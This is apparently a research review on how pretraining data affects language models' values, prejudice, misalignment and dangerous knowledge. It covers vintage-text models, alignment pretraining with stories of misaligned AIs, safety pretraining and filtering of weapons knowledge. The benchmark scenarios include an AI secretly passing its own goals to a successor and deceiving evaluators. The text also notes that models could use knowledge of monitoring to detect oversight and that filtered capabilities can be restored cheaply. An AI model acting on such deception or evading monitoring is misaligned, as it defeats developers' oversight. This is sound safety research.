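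Yakura and colleagues assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and asked them to predict four of the model's moral verdicts and the reasons for them. People had up to three attempts at each, with feedback, and only the best attempt counted. On a scale from 0 to 5, they averaged 4.27 for talkie and 4.43 for GPT-5.5. Talkie's morals were therefore only slightly harder to predict, though the feedback will have helped.

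Participants rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good, both before and after talking to a model. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale with talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 with GPT-5.5. Participants thought less of a whole generation after talking to talkie, though nobody had properly checked the model against that generation. Yakura and colleagues suspect that the choice of topics contributed to the drop, because the past looks worst in its attitudes to women, race and sexuality.

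Their preparation also shows that a values test can easily end up measuring vocabulary. Talkie treated "for a woman to end a pregnancy" as meaning giving birth, so they had to add the word "deliberately". Luo and colleagues found a similar problem with HellaSwag, the test about everyday scenes. When they rewrote suitable questions in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. The wording of a modern values questionnaire could easily make a vintage model's values seem stranger than they are.

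### Prejudice in the Polish press

The norms expressed by Kocur's models depend heavily on the prompt. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" (then an Austrian province), the 107-million-parameter model produced a stock figure of antisemitic writing, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. Given the same phrase, the 349-million-parameter model imitated a population report with invented, contradictory numbers. Given the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice and announcements of an exhibition and a millers' meeting.

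These are single samples, so they don't show whether the prejudice appears only when someone asks for it. Kocur also generated 2,577 continuations of neutral prompts with the larger model, using openings from documents that name no national, ethnic or religious group. About 12.4% of the continuations mentioned one. Kocur read 32 of these 320 and judged three to be prejudiced. If that rate held for the rest, about 1.2% of all the neutral continuations would contain prejudice. Because Kocur read so few, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3%. A historian could accept that rate, but it would be high for a public chatbot.

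Kocur also had five modern language models judge the continuations by the same written criterion. They rated between 6.3% and 39.9% of the flagged continuations as prejudiced. On the 27 that Kocur had also read, their chance-corrected agreement with Kocur ranged from 0.07 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect. The choice of judge therefore affects the measured prejudice about as much as any property of the model might, which is a concern for any comparison of two training corpora that relies on a single automated judge.

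Spelling is also a norm, and it is much easier to count. Polish printers of the period disagreed about whether to write an ending as *-cya* or *-cja*, and *-cja* later became standard. One Lwów newspaper in the corpus used *-cja* 5% of the time, and another used it 98% of the time. Under neutral prompts, Kocur's largest model used it 27% of the time, close to the 33% in comparable real text. When four passages in the older spelling preceded the prompt, the share dropped to 3%.

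The network Andreas trained on a toy encyclopedia adapted to its context in the same way. A collection supplies a range of norms and a typical mix of them, and the prompt shifts the mix. A model can't shift as easily towards norms it has hardly seen. Bielik, a modern Polish model, still used *-cja* 45% of the time after the same four passages. A header saying that the text came from a 1905 newspaper in the old spelling had almost no effect on the model.

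The range depends on what people kept and scanned. The digital library of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków supplied almost four fifths of Kocur's text, and 94% of the documents from the Internet Archive are issues of periodicals. The models have learned from what editors in a few cities were willing to print, and peasants, who made up much of the population, wrote very little of it.

### How the present gets back in

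Comparisons with the past work only if the training data contains no later text. *Temporal leakage* happens when facts or norms from after the cutoff get into a vintage model, and every project in the table has had to deal with it.

Some later text gets past a date filter because of how it is catalogued. Luo and colleagues traced a leaked answer about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to volumes catalogued under the year their series began. Under that system, volumes of a journal founded in 1890 could pass the filter even if they were printed seventy years later. Ranke-4B's developers drop documents with doubtful dates and use the latest date when a document has several, according to an online exchange between vintermann and DGoettlich (2025).

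Old books can also carry later introductions and footnotes, and transcription can add modern material too. Levine and colleagues avoided the most accurate transcription software because it relies on modern AI models, which sometimes inserted modern facts into the old text. They trained a classifier to remove anachronistic documents, but it missed some, and Talkie can still describe some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

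Kocur searched the text itself for signs that it was written later. The word "hitler" appeared in 331 documents that were supposedly from 1918 or earlier. Dates in the text were less reliable evidence, since scanning software had turned 1289 into 1989 in an old encyclopedia. Kocur removed about 2.5% of the collection and later found that between 0.04% and 0.38% of the rest was probably still too recent. The recent text that remained included eleven volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. Even so, the largest model seems not to have learned later history. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, it answered 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince.

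Luo and colleagues tested for leakage more systematically by asking models about 1,744 historical events and having Gemini grade the answers. The table uses their lenient standard, which accepts an answer that shows real knowledge of the event even if it gets the year wrong.

| Model | Knew events before its cutoff | Knew events after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, conversational version | 53.3% | 0.9% |
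| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, smaller instruction set | 20.5% | 0.3% |

These rates are weak evidence that little text from after the cutoff leaked into the training data, because models that recall so little about events before the cutoff would also fail to recall much of what had leaked.

None of these checks would catch values that leaked in from a later period. A search for "hitler" finds a book about the war, but it misses a 1955 preface that apologises, in Victorian vocabulary, for a Victorian novelist's opinions about women. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have picked up later social values this way, and that detecting them would require eliciting particular answers from the model and judging them.

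Modern norms also come back when developers train a base model to converse. Ordinary instruction data would have taught talkie what people today expect of a chatbot, so Levine and colleagues built their own dataset from etiquette guides, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. The earliest etiquette guide they show dates from 1859. In effect, they chose a small collection of explicit norms to shape how the model behaves.

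But this wasn't enough to make talkie follow instructions well. Levine and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers, trained it towards the ones Claude preferred, and afterwards fine-tuned it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's average rating of talkie's instruction-following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this training, an earlier, smaller version of talkie answered in listicles, a format that was uncommon in 1930. A judge model that passes on its formatting preferences might also pass on its opinions, although the researchers didn't test for that.

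This also makes the moral verdicts harder to interpret. Yakura and colleagues say in one passage that their historical model has no instruction tuning and in another that it is instruction-tuned. If the verdicts came from the tuned version, Claude's preferences could have influenced some of them.

### Answers made only of old words

Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of leakage by restricting the vocabulary of the answers in their instruction data, a method they call *lexical grounding*.

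1. They take a passage p from a document published before the cutoff and collect the set of words in it, V(p).
2. They generate an answer from the passage. A program rejects it unless every word belongs to V(p) ∪ A, where A is a short list of function words such as "the", "this" and "thou". Any number must also appear in the passage. The program allows for inflected forms and scanning errors.
3. A language model ranks the surviving answers by quality, and Luo and colleagues keep the best 1,000. Claude Opus writes a question to fit each answer, and people check the results for modern knowledge.
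4. They fine-tune the historical base model on these examples in reverse, so that it learns to write a question for a given answer. It then writes questions for many more grounded answers. After another automated quality check, 287,860 pairs remain.

Suppose a passage reads "The physician bled the patient, and the fever abated." An answer could say that the patient's fever abated after the physician bled him, if "after" is on the list of function words. It couldn't call the treatment useless or mention infection.

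The restriction seems to lower answer quality only slightly. Luo and colleagues compared the version of TypewriterLM trained on the small set with GPT-1900, another vintage model, whose developers had used unrestricted answers from a modern model. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, TypewriterLM's answers won 46.5% of the time.

The vocabulary check offers limited protection against modern values because it restricts the words in an answer but not its claims. If a passage states that a wife should obey her husband, the check would accept the answer "a husband should obey his wife", even though answers are supposed to follow the passage. Modern models also select which answers are good enough to keep. If their selections favour kinder passages, the model trained on those answers will learn kinder norms than those in the nineteenth-century books.

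The safest examples are probably the few that involve no rewriting. For fifteen of the dialogues in an extended version of the small set, Luo and colleagues took the answers word for word from speeches in the British Parliament between 1853 and 1864, though someone still had to choose the speeches.

### Textbooks written by a model

A developer can also have a collection written instead of finding one. Microsoft's phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 2023, is a well-known early example. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* describes how the developers chose 20,000 topics and had existing language models write roughly 20 billion tokens of textbook-style material on them. They added the training data from an earlier model, which was mostly code, and left out general web text.

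They then wrote 86 prompts meant to provoke toxic answers and graded the replies by hand. Phi-1.5 failed on 34, Llama 2 7B on 54 and Falcon 7B on 50. The developers attributed the improvement to the absence of web data. That is plausible, but phi-1.5 may also have learned to avoid abusive language from its textbooks, because the models that wrote them had probably been through post-training that discouraged abuse.

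A model that writes training text can pass on its biases as well as its politeness, as Trhlik and colleagues later suspected of Llama's rewrites. A good score for a base model such as phi-1.5 also doesn't guarantee a well-behaved assistant. In the later 4chan experiment, the cleaner base model was the more toxic one after detoxification.

Generated collections may also be narrower than they look. Twenty thousand topics provide plenty of variety in subject matter, but if one model writes about all of them, every page reflects the same standards of reasonable tone and fair judgement. An old newspaper archive contains worse opinions, but also more people who disagree with them. Datasets built from web scrapes, such as Nemotron-CC, now contain a lot of generated text too, so models trained on them can also inherit another model's standards.

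### What changes along with the values

Vintage and modern models differ in several ways. Talkie and GPT-5.5, for example, differ in size, training method, writing style and the century their text comes from, so we can't attribute their different answers about spanking to the choice of text alone.

Talkie's modern twin removes some of these differences because it has the same architecture and used the same amount of computation in training, according to talkie-lm's model page, *talkie 13b*. The pair is therefore the closest thing to a comparison of a filtered scrape with a chosen collection at a matched budget. Kandpal and colleagues also matched budgets when they compared the Common Pile with FineWeb, but they tested ability, not values.

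Levine and colleagues did the same with the twins. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy but clearly worse on knowledge. Leaving out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing norms. Its benchmark has 866 questions, each of which specifies a historical point of view. One question asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the model has to answer as the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu would have in 1922. The correct answer is that Indians had started it themselves well before Macaulay. One of the wrong answers comes from a British colonial report that credits Macaulay. The researchers checked which answer each model assigned the highest probability.

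| Type of question | talkie-1930, base model | talkie-1930, conversational version | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap in a period text | 39.5% | 37.4% | 18.2% |
| Writing from a specified point of view | 24.9% | 23.8% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 25.1% | 34.1% |

Talkie's base model beats its twin on all three types of question. But each question has three to seven wrong answers, so random guessing would be right 12.5% to 25% of the time if only one answer is correct. On questions about point of view, talkie does little or no better than that. It has learned how people wrote before 1931 much better than it has learned which of them would have held which views. This result is discouraging for a developer who hopes a well-chosen collection will teach a model *particular* people's values, although a larger model might do better.

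Yakura and colleagues recommend repeating their moral questions with the twin in place of GPT-5.5. I would like to see that too, but any difference between Talkie's answers and the twin's could still have two explanations besides the date of the training text. The first is genre. Talkie learned from books, newspapers, patents and court decisions, and its twin from web pages. Judges and editors today also write differently from bloggers, so the two models' moral verdicts might differ because of genre rather than Talkie's 1930 cutoff.

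Poor scan quality also limits what a model can learn from a collection. Levine and colleagues found that, for a given amount of computation, training on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Kocur tried to correct twenty short passages by hand and gave up on nine, some of which alternated line by line between two columns. A model can hardly learn from such a page who did something shameful and who objected to it.

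Developers could separate these explanations by training a few more models. One trained on modern books, newspapers and court decisions would roughly match talkie's genres but not its date, and adding artificial scanning errors would also match its text quality. The Ranke-4B family offers an easier test, because its versions have the same number of parameters and differ mainly in their cutoff. If their answers about married women's work changed steadily as the cutoff moved from 1913 to 1946, genre and scan quality would be unlikely to explain the change.

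## Is it better to remove bad examples or to add and explain good ones?

Adding good examples has worked better than removing bad ones in the few experiments that tried both, at least when researchers measured how a model responds to a harmful request or a temptation to misbehave. Removal did fairly well when they measured only how abusive a base model's text is. All of these models were small, and in the best-known experiment the test questions closely resembled the added text.

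### Stories about AI

The web contains a lot of text about AI, including novels in which computers turn on their makers and research on how an AI might deceive its developers. Post-training teaches a model to answer as an AI assistant, and the model may use this text to predict what an AI assistant would do. Some of the text depicts misaligned AI, which acts against what its developers and users want, for example by resisting shutdown. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* defines *self-fulfilling misalignment* as training on such depictions causing a model to behave the same way.

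Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models from scratch. They use the term *alignment prior* for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays a given character, written P(behaviour | character). In their tests, the character is an AI.

They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on 500 billion tokens from DCLM, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The models differed only in what they learned about AI:

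- The *unfiltered* model kept whatever DCLM contains about AI.
- The *filtered* model lost nearly all of it.
- A third model had the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs misbehave.
- A fourth had the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs behave well.

The filter was a blocklist that removed every document that contained a term such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", or that combined a word like "robot" with a negative one like "kills". Tice and colleagues wanted it to catch all 230 hand-labelled documents about AIs or other intelligent beings in conflict with people, and accepted many mistakes to achieve this. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. They replaced the flagged documents with repeats of others. The filter also removed text in which people argue for good conduct, such as a news report about a public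 meeting on the ethical use of military AI.

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. In one, an AI is designing its successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or secretly pass on its own goals and mislead the evaluators.

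Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts. For each of these, other language models wrote roughly 2,800 documents in which an AI behaves well in a similar situation and about as many in which it behaves badly. The documents were written as research papers, news articles, science fiction and other genres. In the good ones, the AI often considers the misaligned action before rejecting it. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the researchers generated no documents for them.

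### Removal compared with addition

The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action. The last row is an extra model that combined both methods.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |
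| Filtered, with aligned AIs added | 4% | 4% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped far more, even though the bad ones stayed in. One possible reason is that adding good examples doesn't require finding the bad ones. Suppose a corpus contains 100 stories about AIs, and the AI behaves badly in 60 of them. To cut the share of bad stories to about 7% by removal, a developer would have to find and delete 57 of the 60 without losing any good ones. Adding 900 good stories would cut the share to 6%.

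The blocklist removed stories about both good and bad AI behavior, so the filtered model had few examples of AI behavior to follow. It still chose the aligned action 69% of the time on the first set of questions, presumably by relying on what it had learned about how decent people behave.

But a model's behavior doesn't depend only on the number of stories in its training data. Adding millions of documents about misaligned AIs raised the third model's rate by only six points on the questions with matching documents and not at all on the textbook questions, much less than we would expect if only the number mattered.

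### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, with fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference training on about 270,000 pairs of answers. They also trained versions that received the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in a further billion tokens at the end. These late versions used about 500 million synthetic tokens, less than a tenth as many as the versions that received the documents throughout.

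The table shows how often the models made misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents. After post-training, the models were also instructed to be a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| When the documents were added | Aligned AIs: base model | Aligned AIs: after post-training | Misaligned AIs: base model | Misaligned AIs: after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (unfiltered) | 45% | 34% | 45% | 34% |
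| Throughout | 9% | 9% | 51% | 21% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 14% | 67% | 42% |
| At the very end | 1% | 9% | 74% | 43% |

The benefit of the good examples lasted through this post-training. The model that had them throughout chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Adding them at the very end worked just as well by this measure, so a developer can try different documents on an existing base model instead of pretraining a new one each time.

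The strangest result is the 21% for the model that had stories about misaligned AIs throughout its training. It started out slightly worse than the unfiltered model and ended up clearly better. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily suppress a behaviour the model has often encountered, as in the 4chan experiment. But adding the same kind of text late made the final model worse, and they can't clearly explain why. With only one training run for each condition, some of the difference could also be due to chance.

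Adding the good examples slightly lowered average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, from 49% for the unfiltered model to 45% when the researchers added the documents throughout training and 47% when they added them late. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% when they added the documents throughout. Tice and colleagues suspect that the order of the training data contributed to these drops, but they couldn't afford to repeat the runs to check.

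Tice and colleagues also tested whether further fine-tuning would undo the effect. After another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the models' rates stayed close to their levels after post-training. But all four main models became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. This is *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly bad examples starts behaving badly in general. No pretraining mixture consistently reduced it. For example, after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model with the good examples recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

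### How much the test can show

A drop from 45% to 9% sounds like a bad model becoming a good one, but random guessing on two-option questions would score 50%. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to pick an option because of its position. Tice and colleagues asked every question in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores exactly 50%. If a model picks by position a share b of the time, and otherwise chooses the misaligned action at a rate m, its measured rate is

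0.5b + m(1 − b)

With b = 0.75 and m = 0.3, for example, this comes to 45%. Some of the unfiltered model's apparent misalignment may therefore be a failure to engage with the question. This can't explain everything, because the versions with late documents about misaligned AIs scored far above 50%.

The added documents were based on the first set of questions, so a low rate on those questions may only show that the model learned the expected answers. The textbook questions are a better test, but they cover similar subjects, and one model wrote both sets in the same format.

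A further experiment suggests that this resemblance matters. Tice and colleagues tried adding fiction with good AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but it worked much less well than the targeted documents. One possible reason is that most of a novel's text is about other things. Another is that a small model doesn't learn much about whether to deceive its evaluators from a character who behaves well in a very different situation. In either case, the large improvement came from text about the same situations as the test, and a developer can't write such text for situations nobody has thought of.

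Results on a personality questionnaire also suggest a narrow effect. The models hardly differed on the "Big Five" traits, such as agreeableness. The base model trained with the good examples scored lower than the unfiltered one on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of these differences.

Conventional training without the special documents can reach similar rates. Given the same instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, OLMo-2 7B chose the misaligned action 8% of the time, OLMo-3 7B 13% and Llama-2 7B 19%. The experiment shows that text about AI can affect a model's choices, but not that adding it improves on a stronger post-training recipe. Tice and colleagues left out reinforcement learning, and their safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people rather than misconduct by an AI.

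Finally, choosing between two written options is closer to expressing values than to acting on them. The models were too weak for long tasks involving tool use, so nobody tested whether a model that picks "report the vulnerability" would actually report it.

### Why the researchers don't recommend removal

Filtering helped little once good examples were added. After post-training, the model trained with both filtering and good examples chose the misaligned action 7% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained with good examples alone. Tice and colleagues conclude that this gain doesn't justify the complexity of filtering at scale or the risk of losing useful text. They also argue that a model trained without text about AI probably doesn't know what is at stake when an AI deceives people, whereas their good documents explain both the temptation and the better choice.

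Removing bad examples has another drawback that the benchmarks don't measure. A model trained on nothing about misaligned AI would give poor advice to anyone who studies or regulates it. Tice and colleagues still see a use for targeted filtering, for example to remove details of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, since a model could use these to detect when it is being monitored. Dangerous technical knowledge is a separate case, because the purpose of filtering it is to keep the model from learning it.

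### Marking bad text

Developers can also keep bad text and label it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared filtering with four other ways to use a classifier's scores during pretraining. Their models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards. The most successful method overall was *conditional training*:

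1. A classifier scores each sentence, for example for toxicity.
2. Software puts a "good" marker before each sentence that passes a threshold and a "bad" marker before every other sentence.
3. The model pretrains on all the sentences and their markers.
4. When someone uses the model, software puts the "good" marker at the start of its output.

An ordinary model learns the overall mix of text, which has two parts:

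p(text) = p(good) × p(text | good) + p(bad) × p(text | bad)

Marking training sentences as good or bad lets the model learn the two kinds separately, so developers can sample only from p(text | good). The model still learns vocabulary, facts and what abuse looks like from the bad sentences.

Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a passage is toxic. Filtering came second. Korbak and colleagues also tried to stop models from revealing personal data and from breaking a style guide for Python code. Filtering did well on both but reduced general ability more than any other method. Conditional training kept language ability close to that of an ordinary model, although the resulting model was worse at solving programming problems.

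They also tried pretraining a model normally and introducing the markers only for the last half or the last tenth of the data, which worked less well. In simulated attacks designed to extract personal data, the model with markers from the start was as vulnerable after ten rounds as the late version was after one. Neither was safe, since the attacks became more effective with every round.

As in the experiments by Longpre and colleagues, the same toxicity classifier sorted the training text and graded the output, so the results would miss politely worded prejudice. The tests also measured what base models write, not what an assistant agrees to do.

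### Turning harmful pages into lessons

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined marking with rewriting. They worked with 1.7-billion-parameter models and a mixture of educational web pages, code and other text.

1. **Scoring.** Two classifiers rate each page from 0 (safe) to 5. The higher rating counts, which favours recall over precision.
2. **Rephrasing.** Llama-3.1-8B rewrites pages with scores of 1 to 3 so that they explain why the content is harmful or sensitive. It uses twelve formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures.
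3. **Refusals.** Pages with scores of 4 or 5 become conversations in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely declines and explains why.
4. **Moral education.** Llama turns these conversations into articles about the ethics of the request.
5. **Tags.** Software inserts a warning marker at random positions in unsafe text, amounting to 5% of its length.

In one example of rephrasing, a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history, often connected to racism. The conversation adds the moral judgement that the caption lacks, but the excerpt Maini and colleagues print leaves out the city and the year and calls the murders "very hurtful things". Rewriting can therefore lose facts and weaken the language while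 adding an explanation.

The tags allow a text-generation method called SafeBeam. At each step, software considers several possible continuations and checks how likely the model is to produce the warning marker after each one. It discards the half for which the marker is most likely, then keeps the most fluent of the rest. If the probabilities for four continuations are 1%, 2%, 30% and 60%, the software discards the last two, however natural they sound. Because it discards only half, it can't avoid a harmful answer when every continuation is harmful.

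Maini and colleagues added these steps one at a time and measured how often the final models complied with harmful requests. Before measuring, they instruction-tuned every model with refusals and then fine-tuned it on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
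| Score-0 pages and rephrased pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 23.0% |
| Full recipe, with tags and SafeBeam | 8.3% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe than leaving the data unfiltered. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. The difference is only five percentage points, though, and could partly come from variation between training runs.

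The paper describes moral education as the step with the largest gain, but its chart doesn't support this. The rate falls by 2.1 points at that step, compared with 8.5 for refusals and 10.2 for rephrasing. The text gives the final rate as 20.0% instead of 23.0%, but even then moral education would have the smallest gain of the three. Practice in refusing seems to have helped more than articles about why to refuse, although each step built on the ones before it, so the order may have mattered.

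The largest drop, from 23.0% to 8.3%, comes with SafeBeam. SafeBeam is partly a change in how software generates text, and anyone who downloads the model can switch it off. But it also depends on pretraining. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tags only during instruction tuning, the rate after the mathematics fine-tuning was about 30%.

Before that fine-tuning, the approaches performed almost equally well. The standard model complied with 1.6% of harmful requests, the safety-pretrained model with 0.7%, and the safety-pretrained model using SafeBeam with none. The main benefit of the recipe was that it made refusals harder to weaken through fine-tuning. This is valuable for open-weight models that other people fine-tune, but a company that controls its model and retests it after every change would gain less.

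### When to introduce the lessons

Sam and colleagues used the same recipe to compare different starting points, and found that the best time to start depended on how the model generates text. With ordinary sampling, base models were safest when the rewritten material and refusals began after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, starting at about 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting from the beginning of pretraining worked best.

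The researchers suggest that a model may learn only shallow rules if safety lessons start before it has a good grasp of language. They also suggest that SafeBeam benefits from as many examples as possible because it needs a reliable link between the warning marker and harmful text. They didn't test either explanation. Against an automated search for strings that make a model comply, SafeBeam worked better when the lessons started at 20% or 60% than when they started immediately, which doesn't fit the pattern.

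This may help explain why Korbak and colleagues found that markers worked best from the start of training, while Tice and colleagues found that documents about good AIs worked well even at the very end. A model has to learn what a marker means from a huge variety of sentences, but it already understands the words in a document that describes how an AI behaves.

Using the recipe from the beginning didn't seem to harm general ability. The model trained this way averaged 37.2% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 36.1% for the model trained only on safe text. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, they scored 12.7% and 6.0%, respectively. The rewritten pages may have preserved some facts, but the extra synthetic text could also have helped in other ways.

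### Examples and explanations

The good documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment contained both examples of good conduct and reasons for it, so the results can't show which helped. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that explanations matter. They trained models on documents that discuss a *model spec*, a developer's written description of how its model should behave, and then fine-tuned the models. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents had discussed different specs.

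Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated the two more directly, using models with up to 110 billion parameters. In their fictional setting, a model has to pick the right ship out of five for a trading run, based on a charter with seven rules. Midtraining documents covered all seven rules, but the later fine-tuning examples could be answered with only five. They then checked how often the models followed the other two.

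With the documents, GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time, up from 19% without them, and Gemma 3 27B followed them 37% of the time, up from 26%. Both gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents that showed a model following the rules with an equal amount of text that only described such conduct. The good examples therefore taught the models something that descriptions did not.

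Neither approach helped much when fine-tuning favoured the opposite behaviour. In a version where the charter competed with profit, a GLM model that had learned the charter followed it 90% of the time after fine-tuning on examples consistent with both the charter and profit. This fell to 13% when 2% of those examples favoured profit over the charter.

Rules for dispatching imaginary ships are a hard test for explanation, because they are arbitrary and nothing else in the training text supports them. An explanation of a rule against deceiving people has more to build on, because the training text already contains many stories, quarrels and court reports that show why people object to being deceived.

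## When dangerous knowledge is left out of training, is the capability gone?

A model trained without texts on a dangerous subject usually can't answer questions about it. But it can still use the information when someone supplies it, and further training on the missing texts has restored lost performance for less than $100 of computing. Filtering mainly means that anyone who wants the capability must first find those texts. Filtering probably works better on knowledge than on toxicity, because precise facts come from relatively few documents.

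### Four meanings of "gone"

A capability could be gone in at least four senses:

1. The model fails direct questions about the subject.
2. It relearns the subject no faster than a model that never had the knowledge.
3. It can't use the material when someone supplies it.
4. It can't infer the knowledge from what remains in its training data.

Suppose a developer removes every page about tuberculosis from the training data. The model may then be unable to name any drug for the disease. If further training on ten pages restores the subject, while a model that lacks the ability needs a thousand, the first model had a *latent capability*, an ability that ordinary tests miss but modest further training or prompting brings out. The model may also explain the treatment well if someone pastes a hospital leaflet into the prompt, and it may guess the treatment without a leaflet if its training data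 covered enough about bacteria, lungs and antibiotics.

A ratio expresses the relearning test:

R = tokens this model needs to relearn the subject ÷ tokens a model that never had the knowledge needs

An R far below 1 suggests latent knowledge. An R of 1 means the knowledge is gone in this sense, but relearning it may still take little training because the model can build on related knowledge, just as a doctor who has never studied skin diseases would learn about them much faster than a child would. A model's *tamper resistance* is the amount of further training it takes to restore a capability that developers tried to keep out. Tamper resistance matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can train them further and developers can't recall them.

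Researchers have no model completely free of the dangerous knowledge to use for comparison. A filtered model comes closest, so it can serve as the reference for other methods. To test the filtered model itself, researchers usually measure how much further training it needs to match an unfiltered one.

### Direct questions

Researchers mostly test stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. A common one is WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark whose questions are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used it in an experiment at the AI company Anthropic. They removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data and trained a medium-sized model from scratch. It answered 30.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on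 unfiltered data. Guessing would score 25%. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above guessing:

1 − (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The drop of 2.9 points is larger than the measurement error of 0.4 points on each score, but it is small, and the unfiltered model had little knowledge to lose. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose didn't fall significantly.

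The experiment also showed that a filter is hard to judge in advance. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on synthetic documents, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions performed best. But when they added it as a second step after a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data showed slightly more knowledge of the harmful subjects than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents.

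O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that a model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology, by always picking the longest answer. They kept only the 868 questions that three other language models couldn't answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, which tests which answer the model assigns the highest probability without showing the model the options side by side.

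O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strongest filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents, dropping every document with at least two terms from a list. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but a safeguard added after pretraining lowered the score further. Filtering caused no apparent loss in general knowledge, reading or everyday reasoning.

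The filtering removed a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a precision of 44% at 98% recall for the project's classifier, so it flagged more harmless documents than harmful ones. Filtering smaller pieces of text can reduce this problem. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens. For example, a token filter could drop a remark about food poisoning from an article about water-saving greenhouses and keep the rest. When both methods weakened the model's medical predictions equally, token filtering did less harm to its predictions about biology.

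Their main measure was how much compute the filtering wasted as far as medicine is concerned:

slowdown = C ÷ C₀(L)

Here C is the compute used to train the filtered model, L is its loss on medical text, and C₀(L) is the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000 with token filtering and around 30 with document filtering. The token-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute.

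Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't mean the model was 7,000 times worse at medicine. If loss were proportional to C to the power of −0.05, where C is compute and the exponent is invented, a 7,000-fold slowdown would raise loss by 56% and a 30-fold slowdown would raise it by 19%. The 7,000 figure also probably relies on extending a trend line, because the smallest models, with 61 million parameters, used about 1/870 of the largest model's compute if compute grows with the square of the parameter count.

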